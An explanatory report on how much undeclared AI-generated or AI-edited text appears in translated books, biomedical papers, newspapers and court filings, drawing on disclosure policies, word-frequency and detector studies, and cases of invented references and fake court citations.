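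The linguist Emily Bender answers in The Markup that the shortage of translated books comes from publishers' own choices, and that they could pay people to translate more. That is true of a large publisher, but less so of a novelist with no budget. Liesl Yamaguchi, who translates from Finnish, fears that a bad translation prevents a good one by using up the rights and the money. Amazon's terms partly avoid this problem, because authors can publish another translation into the same language elsewhere unless they have enrolled the Kindle edition in a programme that requires exclusivity.

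The argument from access is weaker for Harlequin, which was already paying people to translate its romances. Its claim is that AI will keep the books cheap and numerous. In all these cases, the argument supports making the translation but doesn't justify concealing the use of AI, because a labelled book is just as available as an unlabelled one. A publisher could object that a label would put buyers off and make some translations unprofitable. The experiment suggests that it might, since readers closely associated quality with human work, but a publisher that needs those sales is relying on buyers not knowing something that would change their minds.

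In April 2025 the Federation of European Publishers joined CEATL and the European Writers' Council in demanding that sellers distinguish AI-generated books from human ones. The Council's *A Call for Transparency Regarding AI-Generated Books* (2025) covers books that AI wrote entirely, often under the names of invented authors. It includes no demand for labels on human-written books that AI translated.

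### A person's ideas in a machine's words

An AI-translated book is a hard case because the plot, characters and ideas are still the author's, but a model chose most of the words. Someone reading a thriller to find out who did it may lose very little, but a reader who cares about style loses more, because a translator has to remake the rhythm and the jokes in the new language.

Simard (2024), a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, argues in *Should Machine Translation be Labelled as AI-Generated Content?* that whoever publishes a machine translation should label it. The label would be a short notice with the original language and the fact that AI translated the text. Simard rejects the view that machine translation is merely a filter that the author's text passes through, arguing that translation systems now work much like chatbots and carry the same risks. The EU's exemption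 of AI translations from its marking rules is closer to the filter view.

Simard would allow the publisher to remove the label once a competent bilingual person has checked the entire text and taken responsibility for it, as the translator of a certified document does. CEATL's rule has no such exception, so a carefully post-edited romance novel would need a label under it but not under Simard's. Watermarks would not fit Simard's rule well, because some are designed to survive editing and would remain after a translator had approved every line.

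Simard's exception makes sense for a government notice or a medical leaflet, where the danger is a wrong translation and a thorough check removes it, but it suits novels less well. The readers in the experiment did not compare the English with the original, so their preferences had little to do with accuracy. They preferred the human versions mainly because those were smoother, clearer and more natural. A post-editor can certify that a translation is correct and still leave most of the machine's phrasing in place.

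CEATL's rule, by contrast, is too broad. It would require a notice for any use of generative AI, so a book proofread with a chatbot could carry the same warning as an unedited machine translation. A more specific one-line credit on the title page, such as "Machine translation from the Dutch, revised by [name]", would avoid this by showing buyers where the wording came from and who checked it.

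## How much undeclared AI text is in research journals?

The newest estimate is that about nine in ten biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. In a large sample of research papers published since 2023, only about one in a thousand declared any AI-assisted writing. Most leading journals require a declaration, usually in the paper itself. But some publishers exempt language correction, so undeclared use does not always break a rule.

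### What journals ask authors to declare

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, set the pattern for disclosure rules in February 2023. It ruled out AI tools as authors and told people who write with them to state in the Methods section, or a similar one, which tool they used and how (COPE, 2023). The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wants the disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper, and warns in *Use of AI by Authors* that nondisclosure "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances".

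COPE's statement has no exemption for copy-editing, but large publishers have added their own. Springer Nature's older policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, told authors they did not need to declare "AI assisted copy editing". *Springer AI Guidelines*, a summary by Enago, which sells editing services, says this covered changes to wording, style and tone as long as the AI did not create content by itself. Springer Nature's newer *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers* asks authors to declare AI copy-editing. However, *Nature Methods AI policy*, a commercial blog post by Manusights, reports that the publisher's journal policy only encourages disclosure when AI refines the language and requires it for extensive copy-editing, so authors could reasonably be unsure which rule applies.

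Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* requires authors to declare the use of AI for "substantive changes to sentence structure", but not for basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. This is stricter than Amazon's rule for self-published books, which lets an author have AI reword a whole draft without declaring it. Elsevier also prints the declaration in the published article.

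*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the AI policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure.

### Counting AI use without judging any single paper

Epidemiologists often estimate a pandemic's toll by comparing all deaths with the number expected from earlier years, so they don't have to establish the cause of each one. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to words in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. They took 15.1 million abstracts from the biomedical index PubMed and calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They then drew a straight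 line through the shares for 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and extended it to 2024. A word's excess is the gap between its actual share in 2024 and the line.

The word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected, and "delves" in 28 times as many. Earlier jumps in vocabulary came from new subjects, such as Ebola, Zika and Covid. This time, almost all the words that became unusually common were style words, mainly verbs and adjectives, and a new disease would not explain why hundreds of them rose together.

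*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) extended the method to later papers. For example, based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, 33% of abstracts in December 2025 should have contained the word "these", but 50% did. If the trend is a fair guide, AI added the word to at least 17% of abstracts.

The true number of AI-edited abstracts must be higher. AI may edit an abstract without adding "these", and it may edit one that would have contained the word anyway. Neither adds to the excess. A little algebra corrects for part of this. Suppose that AI edited a share *β* of the abstracts. Then:

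observed share = (1 − *β*) × expected share + *β* × share among AI-edited abstracts

Rearranging gives:

*β* = (observed − expected) / (share among AI-edited abstracts − expected)

Nobody knows what share of AI-edited abstracts contain "these". Assuming the maximum, 100%, gives the smallest possible *β*, (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 25%. If the share were 80%, *β* would be about 36%.

Counting many words together raises the minimum estimate, because an edited abstract that lacks one typical word may contain another. Kobak and colleagues tried two lists for 2024, one of 291 rare words and one of ten common ones such as "crucial" and "insights". They used the simple gap, without the correction, and got 13.6% and 13.4%. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the year's abstracts.

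### The newest estimates

Holzwarth and colleagues tried to estimate the actual share of AI-edited papers, not just a minimum. They chose word lists so broad that almost every AI-edited paper should contain at least one of the words, which makes the assumption that 100% of them do nearly true. They applied the lists to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers published from 2017 to 2025.

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler instead compared how densely papers used such words before and after ChatGPT. Holzwarth and colleagues consider the result too low because the method assumes that people and AI never use the words at the same rate.

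| Source | Text examined | Period | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Siler | Full papers from four publishers | 2025 | 57% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | 2025 | 77% |
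| Holzwarth and colleagues | Full biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% |

The figures for full papers are higher partly because a paper counts if even one paragraph was edited with AI. The 89% is therefore the share of papers with any AI-written or AI-edited text, not the share of text that AI wrote, and it does not show that any particular paper is AI-generated. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimates ranged from 32% in Methods sections to 68% in Discussion sections, where authors interpret their results.

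The main weakness of the method is its reliance on the expected share, meaning the share of papers that would contain a listed word without AI use. People may have picked up words common in AI text from reading it, or may now avoid them so as not to look suspicious. Holzwarth and colleagues think both effects are small, but a small error matters when the word list is broad. They compared countries using a list of 251 words, at least one of which appeared in 95% of papers in 2025. Their estimate of 68% AI use for that list implies an expected share of about 84%. If people's own habits had raised the expected share to 87%, the estimate of AI use would drop to roughly 60%. A simulation recovered the true share of AI use to within two percentage points, but it treated the expected share as known, so it did not test this weakness.

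Surveys give some independent support. Holzwarth and colleagues report that more than 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for writing assistance. The exact figure for December 2025 is uncertain, but AI-assisted writing has almost certainly become normal in biomedicine.

### Use against declaration

He and Bu also examined 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 in the journals whose policies they had classified. They statistically estimated the amount of AI text in the abstracts and found that it grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

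This is a poor test of a disclosure rule. Most of the policies allow AI, so authors could follow them without using less of it. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have come too late to affect the papers.

Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text He and Bu could search, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when estimated AI use was still about 40 times as high. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so authors in those journals do not seem to have been much more likely to disclose.

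The search probably missed some declarations because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Many journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few collect it in a cover letter or through the submission system. But even ten times as many declarations would be only 1% of the papers. More seriously, He and Bu could not distinguish AI-polished text from AI-generated text, so the gap includes authors whose journals did not ask them to declare what they had done.

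The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a manuscript, and could check whether they did. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on 46,500 abstracts submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). It flagged only 40 of the 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT, or 0.22%, although the false-positive rate could be higher for people writing in a second language. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections.

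Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. That rate is low for a compulsory question, but far above the 0.1% that He and Bu found in print. Authors may be more willing to tell a publisher about AI use at submission than to disclose it to readers, but the two samples are too different to be sure.

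In late 2023 the AACR banned peer reviewers, the researchers who assess manuscripts for a journal, from using generative AI. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year, then began rising again. Evanko and Di Natale call this a drop of more than 50%, but by their counts it was 26%, and a change of 12 reviews could be partly chance. In 2024 the detector flagged 348 reviews, or about 87 a quarter, so the ban delayed the growth by a few months at best.

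### A $169 textbook with invented references

Springer Nature published *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, by Govindakumar Madhavan, in April 2025. Reporters checked 18 of the book's 46 references after a tip from a researcher credited with works he had not written. Two-thirds of those checked either cited nonexistent works or contained substantial errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations* (2025).

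Chatbots are known for inventing references, because they can produce a plausible title and author without looking anything up. Madhavan did not answer when asked whether he had used one, and said it was difficult to tell reliably whether text was AI-generated. Springer Nature told the reporters that authors had to declare any AI use beyond basic copy-editing, and the book contained no declaration.

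By 26 June, readers had accessed it 3,782 times. Yung En Chee, an ecologist at the University of Melbourne, found it in her university library's catalogue and asked the library to suspend access or seek an explanation or a refund from the publisher. Retraction Watch reported that the library had removed it by 14 July.

Springer Nature then retracted the book because it could not verify 25 references, according to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025). The publisher did not have to decide whether AI had written the text. The references alone would not have settled that, because Madhavan could have written every chapter and asked a chatbot only for the bibliography. Buyers learned that the book was unreliable, but not whether a person had written it.

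Invented references are easier to act on than undeclared AI use because anyone can check whether a reference exists. In May 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced one-year bans for researchers whose papers contain invented references or other obviously AI-generated content, according to Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026). The policy will catch careless authors, but someone who checks the references and removes the chatbot's stray remarks can still publish an AI-generated paper without declaring it.

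### Language help and the second-language author

Many of the undeclared users are probably researchers who need help with English. Kousha and Thelwall, who tracked words associated with AI in full papers, call its rapid uptake "a welcome development" because it lowers the language barrier. The quotation is from their abstract, reprinted in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT* (2025).

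The differences between countries fit this explanation. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that in 2025 AI use reached 37% of papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% of papers from elsewhere, with Britain at 28% and South Korea at 85%. In 2022, papers from outside the English-speaking countries were less likely to contain the words on the list, many of which are uncommon. By 2025 the two groups were almost equally likely to contain them.

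Part of the difference may come from the method. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use AI just as often but be better at noticing and deleting its unnatural words. If so, a journal that enforced its rules by looking for these words would catch second-language authors and miss native speakers who had used AI just as much.

A vague rule also puts the most pressure on people who need the most help. At Elsevier, a fluent English writer who has AI correct a few commas is clearly exempt. An author who needs every sentence rewritten may have to declare AI use throughout the paper, and under ICMJE's rules could face a misconduct charge for misjudging what to disclose. Alex Glynn, quoted in Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, says publishers should stop exempting "light editing" because it has no clear boundaries. That would remove the guesswork, but second-language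 authors would still have to make more declarations than others, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that stigma may be why authors don't disclose.

Language help is a good reason not to treat nine in ten papers as deceptive. It is less convincing as an explanation of all the undeclared use. More than a third of papers from mainly English-speaking countries showed signs of AI, though some of their authors will have been writing in a second language. AI use was also about twice as common in Discussion passages as in Methods passages, whereas an author with weak English needs help with both. (Methods sections are more formulaic, however, so authors may need less help there or reuse their own earlier wording.)

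For abstracts submitted to its 2026 annual meeting, the AACR let authors use AI to revise or translate text they had written without disclosing it, but required them to disclose any new text that AI produced, according to Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines*. A researcher who drafts in Korean and has a model translate the draft would have nothing to declare, although the model chose nearly all the English words. That matters less than it does in a translated novel, because most people read a paper for its findings rather than its style. Honest authors can follow the rule fairly easily, since they know whether they wrote a draft, but editors would have to ask to see it.

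## How much undeclared AI text is in the news?

In the summer of 2025, about 9% of articles on American newspapers' websites contained AI text, according to an audit that relied on a detector. Only seven of 200 flagged articles carried a disclosure. The share is far lower than estimates for biomedical papers, although the methods differ. But most leading journals require a declaration of AI use, while 186 of 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI.

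### The audit of American newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, the detector later used against Thélyson Orélien's novel. Pangram classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, meaning some passages looked human-written and others did not. A mixed result could mean that AI wrote the flagged passages or only polished them.

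| Articles | Share flagged as AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All | 9.1% |
| Papers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| In English | 8.0% |
| In other languages | 31.0% |

The typical small paper uses little AI, although small papers use more on average than large ones. Their average share was 8.5% but the median was only 2.9%, because a minority of heavy users raised the average. Ownership explains some of this variation. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles from the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% from Hearst.

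Russell and colleagues also examined 44,803 opinion articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of these newspapers' opinion articles and 0.7% of their news articles. Guest contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists, accounted for most of the difference, while veteran columnists almost never used AI. Most of the flagged opinion articles mixed human and AI text.

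The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5%) disclosed AI use. Sampling one article per paper gives a small weekly as much weight as a site that posts hundreds of automated weather reports. Advance Publications discloses AI in its weather reports, 81% of which Pangram flagged, so the disclosure rate across all flagged articles may be higher than 3.5%, though it is unlikely to be high. The researchers also followed ten reporters, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their articles. By 2025, Pangram flagged 40% of their work, up from none before ChatGPT, and none of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers.

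### What the detector's errors do to the estimate

A detector inflates the estimate when it flags human articles and lowers it when it misses AI text. Like the AACR, Russell and colleagues measured false positives on text from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles, a false positive rate of 0.10% (plausible range 0.04% to 0.23%).

At a false positive rate of 0.10%, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be mistakes, which barely changes the result. Even at 0.23%, the estimate would drop from 9.1% to 8.9%. If Pangram also missed a tenth of the articles with AI text, the true share would be about 10%.

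False positives matter more where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged roughly 72 news articles from the three national papers, and between four and 23 of those could be false positives. Russell and colleagues report a 25-fold rise in AI-flagged opinion articles between 2022 and 2025. The starting rate of 0.1% is no higher than the detector's error rate, so the multiple means little, but the increase to 3.4% is too large for false positives to explain.

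Pangram may be less accurate on a local paper's formulaic sports results than on polished opinion articles. But the true share would be below 5% only if Pangram wrongly flagged more than 4% of human-written articles, which is over 40 times the measured rate.

Some of the paper's authors work for the company that sells Pangram, so a comparison with GPTZero, a competing detector, is useful. GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 490 of 500 articles that Pangram labelled human-written, but on only 392 of 500 that it labelled AI-generated. Applied to the whole sample, these rates imply that GPTZero would have flagged between 6% and 10% of articles, depending on how it treated mixed articles. The overall estimate is therefore fairly secure, but the result for any single article is much less so.

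### Later figures and other countries

More recent figures mostly cover other kinds of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages had some AI text in August 2026, and that the share was growing faster each year. The study used an open version of Pangram and corrected for its errors. Without the correction, its estimate of AI use before ChatGPT would have been substantially higher, so the very low error rate in the newspaper audit may not hold for other detectors or other text.

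AI text also reaches newspapers through their sources. *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports Pangram's own count, which found AI text in 48% of the releases distributed through PR Newswire in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier. A newspaper that reprints a release may therefore publish AI text even if nobody in its newsroom used AI. Reporters can also quote AI text unknowingly. Among the articles with long quotations that Russell and colleagues tested, 3.4% of those judged human-written contained a quotation that looked AI-generated.

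Two cases from autumn 2026 suggest how heavily some news sites use AI. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one AI-assisted writer produced most of the business site Quartz, at more than 50 stories a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than ten minutes per story. The local outlet Billy Penn investigated several sites around Philadelphia that it suspected of using AI. Deck (2026) reports in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* that at one of them, centraljersey.com, at least three journalists had stories on their author pages that they had not written.

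There is little evidence from outside the United States. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT rewrote or revised about 2.5% of articles in three Turkish newspapers between 2023 and January 2026. The study sampled 300 articles a year, so a change of one percentage point is three articles. If the detector wrongly flagged 2% of human-written news, those errors would account for most of the 2.5%. The study is therefore weak evidence that Turkish newspapers use less AI than American ones.

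### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a list of summer books, many of which did not exist. One was *Tidewater*, credited to the real novelist Isabel Allende, according to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*. The list was part of a special section, "Heat Index", which The Philadelphia Inquirer also distributed.

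Only the writer, Marco Buscaglia, is known to have been aware that AI was involved. Fortune (2025) reported that he admitted using it for research and said more than half the books were fake. He said he normally checked AI's output but had not this time. King Features, the Hearst company that licensed the section to newspapers, said he had not disclosed his use of AI and ended its relationship with him. Buscaglia told NPR (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*) that the Sun-Times trusted the content it bought to be accurate.

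The writer, the distributor and the newspaper could each have searched for the titles in a few minutes, but none of them did. The distributor and the newspaper apparently relied on someone earlier in the chain to check.

The list had no byline, and the paper did not say that an outside company had produced it. After readers posted pictures of the page online, the chief executive, Melissa Bell, called the errors and the failure to identify the section as outside work "unacceptable", according to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*. The Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for that edition. Both newspapers said they were removing the section from their digital editions and checking the rest of its content, according to AP's *Fictional fiction*.

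A rule requiring the Sun-Times to label AI text would not have helped, because the paper did not know the list contained any. But it knew that King Features had supplied the section and could have said so.

### The Margaux Blanchard articles

Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that, from April 2025, someone using the name "Margaux Blanchard" placed freelance articles with at least six British and American publications. The articles went through editors. Wired published one on 7 May about couples who married inside games such as Minecraft. It quoted a Chicago wedding officiant who does not appear to exist.

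Wired's editor noticed nothing odd during editing, and the writer, Blanchard, responded promptly to notes. Wired became suspicious only when Blanchard could not supply the details needed for its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor then ran the article through two detectors, and both classified it as likely to be human-written. Tobitt reports in *Wired says 'AI-written' story did not have 'proper fact-check process'* that Wired concluded the article was an AI fabrication after looking more closely at the details and corresponding further with the writer.

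Nobody at Wired appears to have known before publication. Wired says the article had neither a proper fact-check nor an edit by a senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. A basic check exposed problems with a story that Blanchard offered Jacob Furedi, editor of the magazine Dispatch, in August. It was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where people supposedly trained to investigate deaths. Furedi could find no such town, and when he asked to see the public records Blanchard claimed to have requested, she ignored the question.

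The publications gave readers different explanations. Two weeks after publishing the article, Wired replaced it with a note saying the article "does not meet our editorial standards". It explained the suspected use of AI only in August, after the trade publication Press Gazette exposed Blanchard. Business Insider replaced two personal essays with a similarly vague notice. Index on Censorship said its article appeared to be AI-written, and Naked Politics told readers its article probably contained false or unverifiable information from experts it could not trace.

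The vague notices mattered to other editors as well as readers. Blanchard was still pitching three months after Wired published her, and cited her earlier articles to seem credible. If Wired had stated its suspicions in May, an editor who searched for her name would have had a warning.

Business Insider later removed at least 34 more articles under 13 other names, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. Business Insider's editor in chief told staff in a memo, reproduced in Roush's *Business Insider EIC* (2025), that the concerns were about the authors' identity or truthfulness. This is a weaker claim than saying AI wrote them all. In Blanchard's own articles, as in Springer Nature's retracted textbook, there is stronger evidence of fabrication than of AI use.

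### What newsroom rules and union contracts require

Russell and colleagues looked for AI policies at 200 newspapers and found 12 that allowed AI and two that banned it. One of the 12 requires journalists to disclose AI's use and limitations to their audience. Some of the other 186 papers may have internal rules, but readers cannot tell whether a paper follows rules they haven't seen.

Rules are stricter for opinion articles. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism from Harvard, contacted 24 American newspapers in 2026, and no editor who replied would accept an opinion article written by AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*). The Australian site Crikey went further and withdrew a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT in editing (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*).

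The inquiry followed a dispute at The Wall Street Journal. In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI to write an opinion article criticising the US Treasury secretary. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal had not told readers and did not add a notice afterwards. Its editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, said the question was whether an article reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that the newsroom follows separate standards, and that some of its staff and their union objected to the precedent.

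Since November 2026, Press Gazette has checked articles for signs of AI before publication and certified them as human-made, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified 'human-made' news outlet*. Press Gazette describes the verification as independent, but it is a partner in the joint venture that issues the certificates. Detectors also passed Blanchard's article at Wired, so a certificate based on a detector needs other checks as well.

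Union contracts can restrict AI more effectively than a published policy, because an arbitrator can enforce them. The contract for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News required 60 days' notice of new AI tools, negotiation in good faith and human oversight. In 2024 Politico introduced AI-written live summaries of political events and a tool that generated reports for paying subscribers. According to the union's account of the arbitrator's ruling, the summaries appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

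In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice and by letting the tools work without human oversight. Politico shut down both tools in 2026 as part of the remedy, according to the union's parent body, the NewsGuild. Human oversight protects readers from some errors, but neither provision required Politico to tell readers when it published AI text.

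### Does an editor's review make a label unnecessary?

The argument for leaving AI text unlabeled is that readers trust the publication, which is responsible for every word regardless of who or what drafted it. EU law exempts some reviewed text from labeling on similar grounds. The argument is reasonable for a weather report, because readers mainly want to know whether it will rain, and an editor can check the forecast against the data.

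But the argument holds only if an editor properly checks the text. Politico posted its summaries without such a check, and Wired's editor worked on Blanchard's article without confirming that the people in it existed. Russell and colleagues checked 100 published articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found false or unsupported claims in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Part of the gap may be due to differences between the newspapers, since a small newsroom that relies on AI may also have few editors. Even so, any review those 41 articles received was not good enough to replace a warning to readers.

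Even a careful review may not establish who wrote a text. The New York Times bars outside contributors from using generative AI. Jonathan Alpert says he and its editors revised his November 2026 opinion article several times. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the detector Pangram classified more than 70% of the article as AI-generated. Alpert denies using AI, and the detector may be wrong. If it is right, the editors published AI text that their rules forbid, even after those revisions.

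Readers of opinion writing also expect more than accuracy. Gigot defended the article by saying that nobody could doubt it was Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". That addresses the suspicion that Druckenmiller did not believe the argument, but not the objection of a reader who assumed he had written it. Kennedy (2026), in *AI commentaries are an abomination*, points out that staff and consultants already ghostwrite many such articles for politicians and executives. The comparison weakens the case for treating AI as a unique deception, but it does not justify hiding either practice, and a newspaper could disclose both.

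Publishers have a commercial reason not to disclose their use of AI. In a 2026 survey by the British regulator Ofcom, 56% of adults said they trusted AI-written news less than human-written news (Zhang, 2026, *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*). A bare "written with AI" label might therefore make readers distrust an article that an editor had checked thoroughly. A fuller label can address that by also mentioning the editor's review. One of the notices tested in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) said that AI had drafted substantial parts of the article and that human editors had reviewed the final version.

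## What happens when AI text enters legal documents unannounced?

People usually discover AI text in a legal document only when they notice an invented case or quotation, and courts then punish the error more than the failure to disclose AI use. By October 2026, a public database listed 2,184 court decisions involving such errors. Some courts now require people to declare AI use in their filings, while others rely on lawyers' existing duty of accuracy.

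### What a lawyer's signature covers

Buyers of a novel generally assume that the named author chose the words, but judges do not assume this about a lawyer's argument. Junior colleagues often draft legal documents, and the lawyer who signs takes responsibility for the whole text. The English High Court applied the same principle to AI in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who rely on AI research must check it, just as they answer for a trainee's work.

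A filing can therefore contain AI text without misleading the judge about anything that matters to the case. Such a filing resembles the clerk-drafted judicial opinion in Paralikas's comparison. Garfield Law, a regulated English firm, uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents. Its regulator required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable, according to *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) by the Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales.

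People who represent themselves don't have a lawyer's professional duties. They must not knowingly mislead the court, but judges can't rely on their legal research as they would on a lawyer's. An AI declaration could be more useful from them than from a lawyer, because it would warn the judge that the cases they cite might not exist.

### Counting the errors that courts caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the database of court decisions. It listed 2,184 decisions on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. The rest come from many legal systems, with early entries from Britain, Australia and Brazil. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

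The database had 1,455 entries on 17 May, so Charlotin added about five a day over the next five months. Some of these may be older decisions that he found late, and courts and opponents may be checking citations more often, so the growth does not show how fast the errors are increasing.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that someone relied on material that AI had made up. An opponent's allegation is not enough, although he includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He does not try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

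The total therefore counts errors that courts caught and is a poor measure of undeclared AI use. It omits an undeclared brief written entirely by a model if the citations are sound, even if the court required a declaration, but includes a case where a litigant declared using AI and still cited an invented case.

Lawyers certainly use AI far more than the database shows. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. But using AI at work does not necessarily mean filing text that it wrote. A separate British tracker reached 100 cases, both suspected and confirmed, in October 2026, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

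### Five cases that did not exist

The first widely publicised incident was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they defended the fake cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

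*Ayinde* shows how hard it can be to establish where such citations came from. Haringey, a London council, had decided that Ayinde did not have a priority need for housing. He took it to court for refusing to house him while it reviewed that decision. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, wrote and signed his grounds of claim, which cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide interim housing, although the statute provides only that they "may".

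In February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. Forey drafted a reply, and the law centre that had instructed her sent it in March. In it, the law centre described the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. The council eventually housed Ayinde, but asked the court to make his lawyers pay for the time it had wasted on the citations.

At a hearing in April, Forey told Mr Justice Ritchie that she had copied *El Gendi* from her own list of cases. He rejected this because she could not have found and listed a case that never existed. He said that he could not determine whether she had used AI, but he did not need to, because citing invented cases was improper whatever their source. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

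The matter then went to two senior judges, who considered whether the lawyers had breached their duties to the court. In a witness statement, Forey denied using AI for her research. The evening before the hearing, she filed a second statement saying she might have read AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. She could not produce her list because, she said, a senior colleague had advised her to delete it.

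The judges noticed the American spelling "emphasized" and the rather formulaic prose, but they did not find that AI had written the grounds. In their view, either Forey had deliberately invented the cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison.

The judges nevertheless decided not to start contempt proceedings against Forey. Their reasons included her inexperience, the difficulty of settling the facts in a summary procedure, and doubts about how others had trained and supervised her. They referred her to the barristers' regulator, and referred the law centre's solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, to the solicitors' regulator. They cleared the paralegal who had sent the March letter.

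The costs order did not depend on proof of AI use, and neither did Springer Nature's retraction of its machine-learning textbook. If the council had complained only that Forey had failed to declare AI, it would have had to prove that she had used it, which two courts could not establish.

The judges' two possibilities do not easily cover a lawyer who copies an AI answer from a search page without recognising it as AI-generated. The judges had no evidence that Forey had done this, but a senior prosecutor apparently did in 2026. Ravinder Dhillon cited a non-existent case to the High Court on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search, as quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A lawyer who did not know the answer was AI-generated could honestly leave out an AI declaration,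 but looking up the case would still reveal the mistake.

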